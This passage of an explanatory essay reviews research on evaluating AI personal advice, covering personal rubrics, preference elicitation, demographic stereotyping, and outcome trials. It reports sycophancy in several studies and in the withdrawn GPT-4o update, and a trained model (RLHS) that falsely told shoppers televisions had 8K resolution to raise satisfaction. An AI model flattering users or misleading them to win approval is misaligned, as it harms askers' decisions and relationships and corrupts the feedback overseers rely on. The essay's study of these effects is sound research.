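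Belay and colleagues tested the method on 40 datasets in 18 languages and found that it classified texts better than models trained on the majority vote or on each rater separately. But they scored all the methods against majority labels, so the improvement shows that knowing about the groups helps to predict the majority. It doesn't show whether the groups represent minorities fairly. The datasets also cover sentiment, emotion and hate speech, and people might split into quite different groups over advice.

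### Criteria for one person

The asker has to live with the decision and knows best what they value, which is a strong argument for scoring advice by their own criteria. With a list of m personal criteria, the simplest score is the share that a reply meets:

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[\text{the reply meets criterion } j]$$

The term after the sum is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, so a reply that meets four of five criteria scores 0.8. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with criteria that a language model works out from a person's past writing. The system discards any proposed criteria that the person's earlier texts don't consistently meet. Training then rewards the model for criteria that score the person's own text above imitations of it.

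The researchers tested the criteria on Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines. In this table, a text passes only if it meets every one of the writer's criteria:

| | Writer's own text | Best imitation | Text from a model without the writer's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93.1% | 90.5% | 27.2% |
| Reddit posts | 84.8% | 77.0% | 21.9% |
| News headlines | 83.2% | 81.4% | 33.1% |

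The criteria easily distinguish a person's writing from generic text, but they separate it from a good imitation by only 2 to 8 percentage points. This is still better than before training, when the same small model produced usable criteria for only 49% of the Amazon reviewers, and those criteria passed the best imitations about as often as the real reviews.

The larger problem for advice is that the "right answer" here is something the person wrote, and people don't necessarily want advice that resembles their own writing. Someone who writes long, anxious messages may want a short, calm reply. Criteria for advice would have to come from replies the person found useful, or from what they say they want. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) comes closer, because it grades answers to a person's question against a list of aspects that person expects.

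Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, add a weight for each criterion:

$$\text{Alignment} = \sum_j w_j\, g_j$$

Here g_j is a grade of up to 5 for how well the reply matches the person's wishes on point j, and the weights w_j add up to 1. Suppose the asker with the job offer gives practicality a weight of 0.7 and empathy 0.3. If reply A gets a 2 for practicality and a 5 for empathy, it scores 2.9. Reply B, with a 5 for practicality and a 2 for empathy, scores 4.1.

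The weights and wishes apply to one question at a time. Li, Bose and colleagues give the example of a person who wants technical terms when studying medicine for an exam but plain language in their own medical emergency. A profile that stored "likes technical terms" would be wrong in the emergency.

### Finding out what the asker wants

Even a good formula is useless if nobody knows the criteria. Li, Bose and colleagues point out that users often can't put their needs into words, and tested whether models could discover those needs by asking questions. They gave 21 models problems from ten existing tests, along with simulated users who had hidden preferences and answered only what the model asked. Each model answered once knowing nothing about the user, once after a conversation of up to five turns, and once with the full list of preferences.

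In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test (29%), answers given after a conversation in which the model could ask about the user's preferences matched those preferences less well than generic answers did. Models asked an average of only about one and a half questions, and those that asked more tended to do better. Accuracy fell from 65.2% for generic answers to 61.8% when models had the full list of preferences and 60.1% when they had to ask.

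These results are only a rough guide to personal advice. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, are several generations old, and the users weren't real. Most of the problems had one correct answer, so the preferences concerned how to explain it rather than what a person should do. The losses were greatest in mathematics and logic, while the test of everyday social situations, which is closest to advice, gained the most from the questions. It was also hard to tell which preferences mattered, since three people who judged whether preferences were relevant to a problem agreed only moderately (0.46 after correction for chance).

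Real people may also have no settled criteria to discover. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for writing a rubric, applying it to a text and revising either one. Six people used it from start to finish and averaged 1.9 rounds of revision before they were satisfied. One noticed that a criterion for organization was also measuring grammar, and narrowed it. Another said that applying a new rubric immediately exposed its flaws, but found it overwhelming to judge the rubric and the essay at once.

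A study of six people writing essays and stories is weak evidence about advice, but Bai and colleagues cite earlier work with the same finding. People add, split and change criteria as they see more examples, which researchers call "criteria drift". An asker might list "a clear plan" as their only criterion, then realize on reading reply B that they also wanted the reply to acknowledge how hard the choice is.

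People's criteria for good advice can change as they read replies, so it is difficult to say when those criteria are final. Criteria written before the asker has seen any replies may leave out things they care about, while criteria revised afterward may just describe the reply they already liked. A benchmark could collect both versions and test the revised one on new replies. If it still predicts which replies the asker prefers, the revision probably reflects something they care about.

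The most serious objection to relying on personal criteria is that they can be bad. Someone may want a reply that agrees with them, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the replies people preferred were, on average, more agreeable than the ones they rejected. Personal criteria can therefore reward sycophancy, which is another reason for developers to set minimum standards.

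### Guessing from who the asker seems to be

If a user doesn't state any criteria, a model may infer them from the user's age, background or way of writing, even without instructions to do so. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how slang or a passing mention of Kwanzaa, an African American celebration, can shift a model's later recommendations toward stereotypes.

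Guessing people's preferences from traits such as age can raise an average score while serving some people worse. Suppose 70% of an age group would choose security over growth. A model that knows only the asker's age and always recommends security will suit 70% of the group, compared with 50% if it chose between the two at random. But the other 30% will get unsuitable advice every time instead of half the time.

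*Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that in five of seven models, adding a demographic profile of the user raised average accuracy in matching people's values by up to 0.27. The profile pulled answers toward a prototype of the user's group, at the expense of individual differences. The study recommends judging personalization by how well it preserves those differences, not by average accuracy within a group.

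A model's guesses about the asker can also remove options without the asker noticing. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models given user profiles and stored memories consistently left out more useful options than models without them. For advice requests, the chance of losing a useful option varied with the user's gender, age and physical health. Little is known about how this affects people. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed users of personalized models, but instructed the models not to speculate about users' traits.

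Benchmark designers can test for stereotyping by changing one detail of a question. They could send the job-offer question once from a son and once from a daughter, and list the options in each reply. If "take the job and arrange care" appears much less often for daughters over many pairs, the model is inferring values that the asker never mentioned. The test should also include pairs in which the asker states a value, because a model that gives the same advice whatever values people state would pass the first test.

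If the asker can't describe their criteria, a model could also offer two replies from the acceptable set and let them choose. Someone who can't say how much they value sympathy over planning may know which reply they prefer when they see A and B side by side. Their choice is evidence of what they want on this particular question, and it doesn't depend on what other people of their age or sex usually want.

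## Advice people like and advice that helps them

An asker who picks reply A over reply B has shown which reply they like, but the other one might have done them more good. "Helpful" can mean at least four things, and researchers measure each of them differently:

- **The asker approves.** They rate the advice highly, click a thumbs-up or want to use the chatbot again.
- **A bystander approves.** Somebody with no stake in the matter thinks the advice is good. Forum votes and paid raters measure this, and judge models imitate it.
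- **The asker follows the advice.** They do what it recommends, or at least report doing so.
- **The asker is better off.** Their life goes better than it would have gone without the advice.

The person with the job offer might find reply B cold, while members of a careers forum admire it. That person might still follow the reply's plan, take the job, and six months later regret leaving their mother.

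The fourth meaning is the hardest to measure because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the advice. Researchers therefore assign people at random to an advice group or a control group and compare the averages:

$$\text{Effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{advice}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

Here Ȳ is a group's average on an outcome measure, such as satisfaction with life three weeks later. Suppose satisfaction rises from 6.0 to 6.5 out of 10 in the advice group and from 6.0 to 6.4 in the control group. The advice then accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.5-point rise. The result also depends on what the control group does. Comparing advice with no conversation tests whether the chatbot helps at all, whereas comparing two chatbots only tests which one helps more.

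### Flattery and the willingness to apologize

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested whether people approve of advice that makes them behave worse toward others. The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models responded to 3,027 everyday requests for advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum AmITheAsshole, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature. They affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

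The 49% seems to be an average of three rather different measures. On everyday requests, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models were 48% higher. This apparently means 48 percentage points, or a rate of about 87%, because the paper's chart shows it as a difference from the human rate. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases and the humans in none. On the harmful statements, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

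The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the forum had decided the poster was in the wrong. A second group of people would probably have sided with some of those posters. The researchers say their findings held up when they used crowdworkers' judgments instead of the forum's. The rates also exclude replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the action. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers to everyday requests took an explicit position, though those that did usually sided with the user.

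Three experiments with 2,405 people then compared a sycophantic reply, which endorsed the person's behavior, with one that disapproved of it. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives in a live chat. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic reply in points on scales from 1 to 7:

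| | Imagined dilemma, tone varied | Imagined dilemma, stated source varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the sycophantic model more. A benchmark that used the participants' own ratings would have ranked it first in every experiment. Neither making the reply's tone warm or neutral nor telling people that a human had written it significantly changed how right they felt or whether they would try to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologized or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

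The live chat had the smallest effects, and it is the best guide to ordinary use because people had a stake in the conflict. Each effect may also come partly from the disapproving model making people more apologetic. People often took supposedly neutral replies as approval, so Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, did include a neutral model. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a neutral conversation did. Those measures aren't the same as willingness to apologize, so the two results can both be right. But sycophancy alone may do less harm than the comparison with disapproval suggests.

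Being less willing to apologize isn't always harmful, either. Someone who stops apologizing to a bullying partner, for example, may be better off. It looks harmful in the imagined dilemmas, where outsiders had already judged the person to be in the wrong, but nobody judged who was wrong in the real conflicts.

### Strangers as a check on flattery

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the choice of human baseline in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (July 2026). Meng accepts that training models to satisfy users may bias them toward agreement, and calls sycophancy a predictable result of such training. But Meng also has two reservations, which Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. The first is that people flatter each other too, so highly rated comments and expert replies may not reflect how people really talk. The second is that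 a less sycophantic model might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

Cheng and colleagues replied under the same title. They agree that any single baseline is imperfect, because the right amount of agreement depends on whether someone wants an adviser, a neutral opinion, an editor or an assistant. They chose people with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because users often see AI as neutral. It is still unknown whether models agree with users more than close friends do. They also cite their second experiment, in which people who saw the adviser as more objective were more affected by its flattery.

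This dispute is mostly about how sycophantic the models are. It matters less for the three experiments, which compared two kinds of AI reply and didn't depend on a human rate of agreement. Meng's second reservation does apply to them, since askers rated the flattering replies higher, and a developer who removes the flattery may lose users.

Forum verdicts, which provided part of the human baseline, are useful here because the voters are strangers who gain nothing by telling a poster they behaved well. Askers rated flattering advice highly, and comparing it with the forum's verdicts revealed the flattery. A benchmark could therefore record both the asker's rating and the forum's verdict, and treat a large gap between them as a warning sign.

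Strangers can correct this bias only when they have something to judge besides the asker's wishes. In a quarrel, they can speak up for the absent person, although they too have heard only one side. They have much less to offer on the job-offer question, where the asker and the forum may rate advice differently just because they have different priorities.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and quickly withdrew it as too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

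OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. This update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and the company believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

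Before the release, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, so the company had to weigh these testers' impressions against the favorable results, and it decided to release the model.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had enough evidence of a problem to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a roughly day-long return to the previous version. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when user ratings are good.

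OpenAI's account, which it calls an early assessment, doesn't establish that the thumbs data caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The episode does show that a product can score well with users even when its developer considers it a failure.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction would catch advice that people come to regret, but it is still a measure of approval. A user who never learns that they treated a friend badly may remain satisfied with the advice for years.

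Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, reproduced the problem under controlled conditions. They trained small Llama models to advise shoppers played by a larger model. They trained one version on the shopper's satisfaction right after the conversation. They also scored the actual value of each outcome. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 scored 0.8.

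During training, satisfaction rose while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, the model claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper needed, when neither did. When the shopper instead gave feedback after seeing a simulated result of the purchase, satisfaction and true value both rose.

Whether advice helped is easy to measure in shopping because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, but a simulation can't predict how someone will feel about having left their mother. Still, the study gives a reason to delay the asker's rating until they have learned something that the adviser can't persuade them to doubt.

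### Ratings and influence

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warning people about a chatbot's flattery makes them discount what it tells them. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic model. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the model might agree with them even when they were wrong. A longer version added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

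Both warnings lowered people's trust in the model and their interest in using it again, and the longer one also lowered their ratings of the quality of the model's replies. Neither significantly changed how right people felt they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A developer who saw only the ratings could think that the warnings had made people less susceptible to flattery.

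The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title implies, because all the effects were small. With the longer warning, perceived objectivity fell by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and belief in being right fell by a similar 0.09, which wasn't. The results do rule out a sizable benefit and, for the longer warning, even an increase of 0.1 standard deviations in willingness to repair.

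Askers can distinguish some kinds of support when researchers ask about each one separately. In one experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 391 people discussed a personal situation and rated the support they received. They rated a sycophantic model higher than a neutral one for emotional support, validation and certainty, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. In another experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than other participants to say that their chosen model had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

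### Two weeks later

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran the largest trial to follow up with people after they discussed a problem with a language model. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 2,302 people, broadly representative of UK adults, into nine groups. Eight groups spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem of their own with GPT-4o. The ninth, the control group, talked to it about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants took part in the follow-up two to three weeks later.

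Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about a hobby. Even when the advice was hard to reverse or could have serious consequences, more than 60% followed it. Whether people follow advice is therefore a weak sign of its quality, since they might have followed bad advice just as readily. The trial couldn't test that, because a filter replaced potentially harmful messages, which made up 0.09% of everything the model wrote, before anyone saw them.

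To measure well-being, the researchers combined ten questionnaires, on subjects such as mood, sleep, physical symptoms and work, into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group, relative to their starting scores. At the follow-up they scored only 0.02 lower, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. So the advice brought no detectable lasting gain over a chat about hobbies, and any gain it did bring was probably small.

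Two of the trial's results would have been misleading without a control group. People who followed the advice about their problems improved by 0.11 more than those who didn't, but the same gap was 0.17 among people who had talked about hobbies, so the first gap doesn't show that the advice worked. Perhaps people who act on suggestions are already motivated to change their lives. Similarly, 6% to 8% of participants developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, but at much the same rate in every group.

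The control group also talked to a chatbot, and its mood improved for a while, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. It covered one short conversation with one model, and people reported their own behavior. Two or three weeks may also be too soon to see the benefits of a career decision. The well-being measure is an aggregate score, in which less worry about work could cancel out worse sleep, but Luettgau and colleagues checked depression and anxiety separately and found no difference between the groups.

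### Five days and three weeks

Google DeepMind's trial, *Tailored to you*, tested whether personalized advice changes how people respond to a chatbot. The 992 participants discussed relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. In one group, the model had access to earlier conversations. In another, it had a summary of a long questionnaire about the user, and in the control group it had no personal information.

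Over the five days, people in all three groups came to find the model more useful and feel closer to it. Perceived usefulness rose by about 0.12 standard deviations per session and closeness by 0.19, and personalization made no significant difference to either. A developer who tested only the personalized models could easily have credited personalization with the rise.

After the first session, people with a personalized model were less inclined to take its advice, by 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the questionnaire group. The memory group's model had no earlier sessions to draw on yet, so its personalization instructions probably caused the drop. The gap later narrowed somewhat for the questionnaire group. But in the UK trial, giving the model personal information raised the share of people who later reported following the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The two trials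 used different instructions and asked about advice at different times, so people's first reaction to a model's advice may not predict what they eventually do.

By the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Participants in the control and memory groups had become less comfortable asking humans, but those in the questionnaire group had not. Every group used AI, so it is unclear whether the conversations caused the decline. The study also didn't measure whether anyone's relationships improved.

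Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues studied 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants either had 12 conversations about personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or used no model for the study. They found the sycophantic model more helpful than the neutral one and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. But those who used the sycophantic model ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The three models had similar effects on emotional well-being.

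A difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had classed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They had also picked topics where uncritical support could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Still, askers' approval of the advice and their satisfaction with at least one part of their lives moved in opposite directions. Kumar and colleagues' raters couldn't have detected that, because they only imagined someone following advice for a few months.

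### Can outcomes serve as a metric?

The economist Steven Levitt showed in *Heads or Tails* (2021) that researchers can measure the results of advice even on very subjective questions. He recruited people who couldn't decide whether to make a change, such as leaving a job or a partner, and used a coin toss to advise them. According to 80,000 Hours' *Randomised experiment*, people flipped the coin 22,500 times and rated their happiness two and six months later. On important decisions, people advised to make a change were more likely to do so, and were happier after six months than those advised to stay put.

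The result is an average for people who were truly undecided, so it doesn't mean that the person with the job offer should go. But it shows that advice can affect people's happiness for months, and that a chatbot which always recommends caution could harm people in ways that no rating of its replies would reveal.

Such studies need many participants and a lot of time. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, a simple trial needs about 16/d² people in each group. Detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 400 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,600. Models also change faster than the life outcomes these trials measure. The version of GPT-4o in the UK trial was already 14 months old when the trial began. Outcome trials are therefore better for learning which qualities of advice matter than for ranking the latest models.

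Replies differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to link an outcome to one quality. Researchers can address this by varying each quality independently. In the UK trial, the eight advice groups covered every combination of three instructions: whether to emphasize safety, whether to give specific or general advice, and whether to use personal information. Using personal information raised well-being at the follow-up by 0.05. Asking for specific, actionable advice had no detectable effect.

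The instruction to be actionable raised the share of messages containing advice by only about 0.02, whereas the gap between the advice groups and the hobby group was 0.52. The advice in the two conditions was probably too similar to lead to different results, so the lack of a difference doesn't show that practicality is unimportant. A useful trial would first have to confirm that readers can tell the practical replies from the others.

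An outcome can also be ambiguous. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a healthcare experiment in which patients in the AI-advice group were 7% less likely to return to the same hospital within two weeks. More of them may have recovered, or more may have gone elsewhere, and the researchers don't treat the result as direct evidence of better health.

Personal advice is hard to evaluate by its results because people disagree about which results are good. If taking a job raises the asker's income but means they see less of their mother, a trial could count this as a success or a failure, depending on whether it measured income or closeness to family. Measuring general happiness doesn't resolve the disagreement, since some people would accept being less happy to do what they think is right. The mother's welfare matters too, and a trial that measures only the asker's outcome leaves it out.

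One solution is to have askers name the results they care about before they see any advice, then score those results later. In the experiment in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), conversations with language models temporarily shifted people's values toward a more personal focus, so results named after the advice may already reflect it.

### Calibrating cheaper scores

Developers can't run a three-week trial for every update, but they could use an occasional trial to learn what their cheaper scores are worth. It would work like this:

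1. Give askers replies that vary at random in qualities such as empathy and practicality, and have a judge model score each reply.
2. Measure the askers' outcomes some months later.
3. Find the formula that best predicts the outcomes from the scores.
4. Apply the formula to replies from new models.
5. For each new model, follow up a small sample of askers to check that the predictions are still right on average.

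Suppose the outcome is satisfaction out of 10, and the best formula is 5 + 0.1 × empathy + 0.4 × practicality. Reply A scores 5 for empathy and 2 for practicality, so its predicted outcome is 6.3. Reply B scores 2 for empathy and 5 for practicality, so its predicted outcome is 7.2. The weights now come from what happened to people, but they describe only the average asker.

The random variation in the first step is essential. Without it, people with easily solved problems may receive more practical advice and also do better afterward, which would make practicality look more valuable than it is.

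The last step guards against what statisticians call the surrogate paradox, where a change improves an easily measured score but harms the outcome, even though the two normally rise together. Practical replies might help because their writer understood the problem, but a model trained to score highly on practicality could learn to add steps without that understanding. If the formula predicts an average of 7.2 for that model and the follow-up average is 6.4, the developer knows the formula no longer applies.

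Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested a method of this kind on five versions of a chatbot, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They scored the answers with a cheap judge model and a second judge that cost 16 times as much. With the expensive judge scoring only 5% of the answers, their method ranked pairs of versions correctly 99% of the time, at about a fourteenth of the cost of using that judge for every answer. It also flagged a deliberately unhelpful version, whose quality the formula had overestimated. Without calibration, the margins of error around the cheap scores did not include the true value in any of the 50 repeats of the test.

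The expensive measure in that study was a score from GPT-5, so the study shows that one judge's scores can predict another's, but it doesn't show that either can predict how people fare. Nobody seems to have calibrated scores for separate qualities of personal advice against what later happened to the people who asked for it, with a control group.

The UK trial comes closest, because Luettgau and colleagues checked which of the askers' first ratings predicted whether they followed the advice. The intention to follow it was the best predictor, and people were also somewhat more likely to follow advice they found surprising. Ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was didn't detectably improve the prediction, perhaps because those judgments had already shaped people's intentions. But a score calibrated on whether people follow advice would reward persuasive advice whether or not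 it helped. Calibrating on well-being would have been hard with these data, because the advice had almost no effect on well-being for the ratings to predict.
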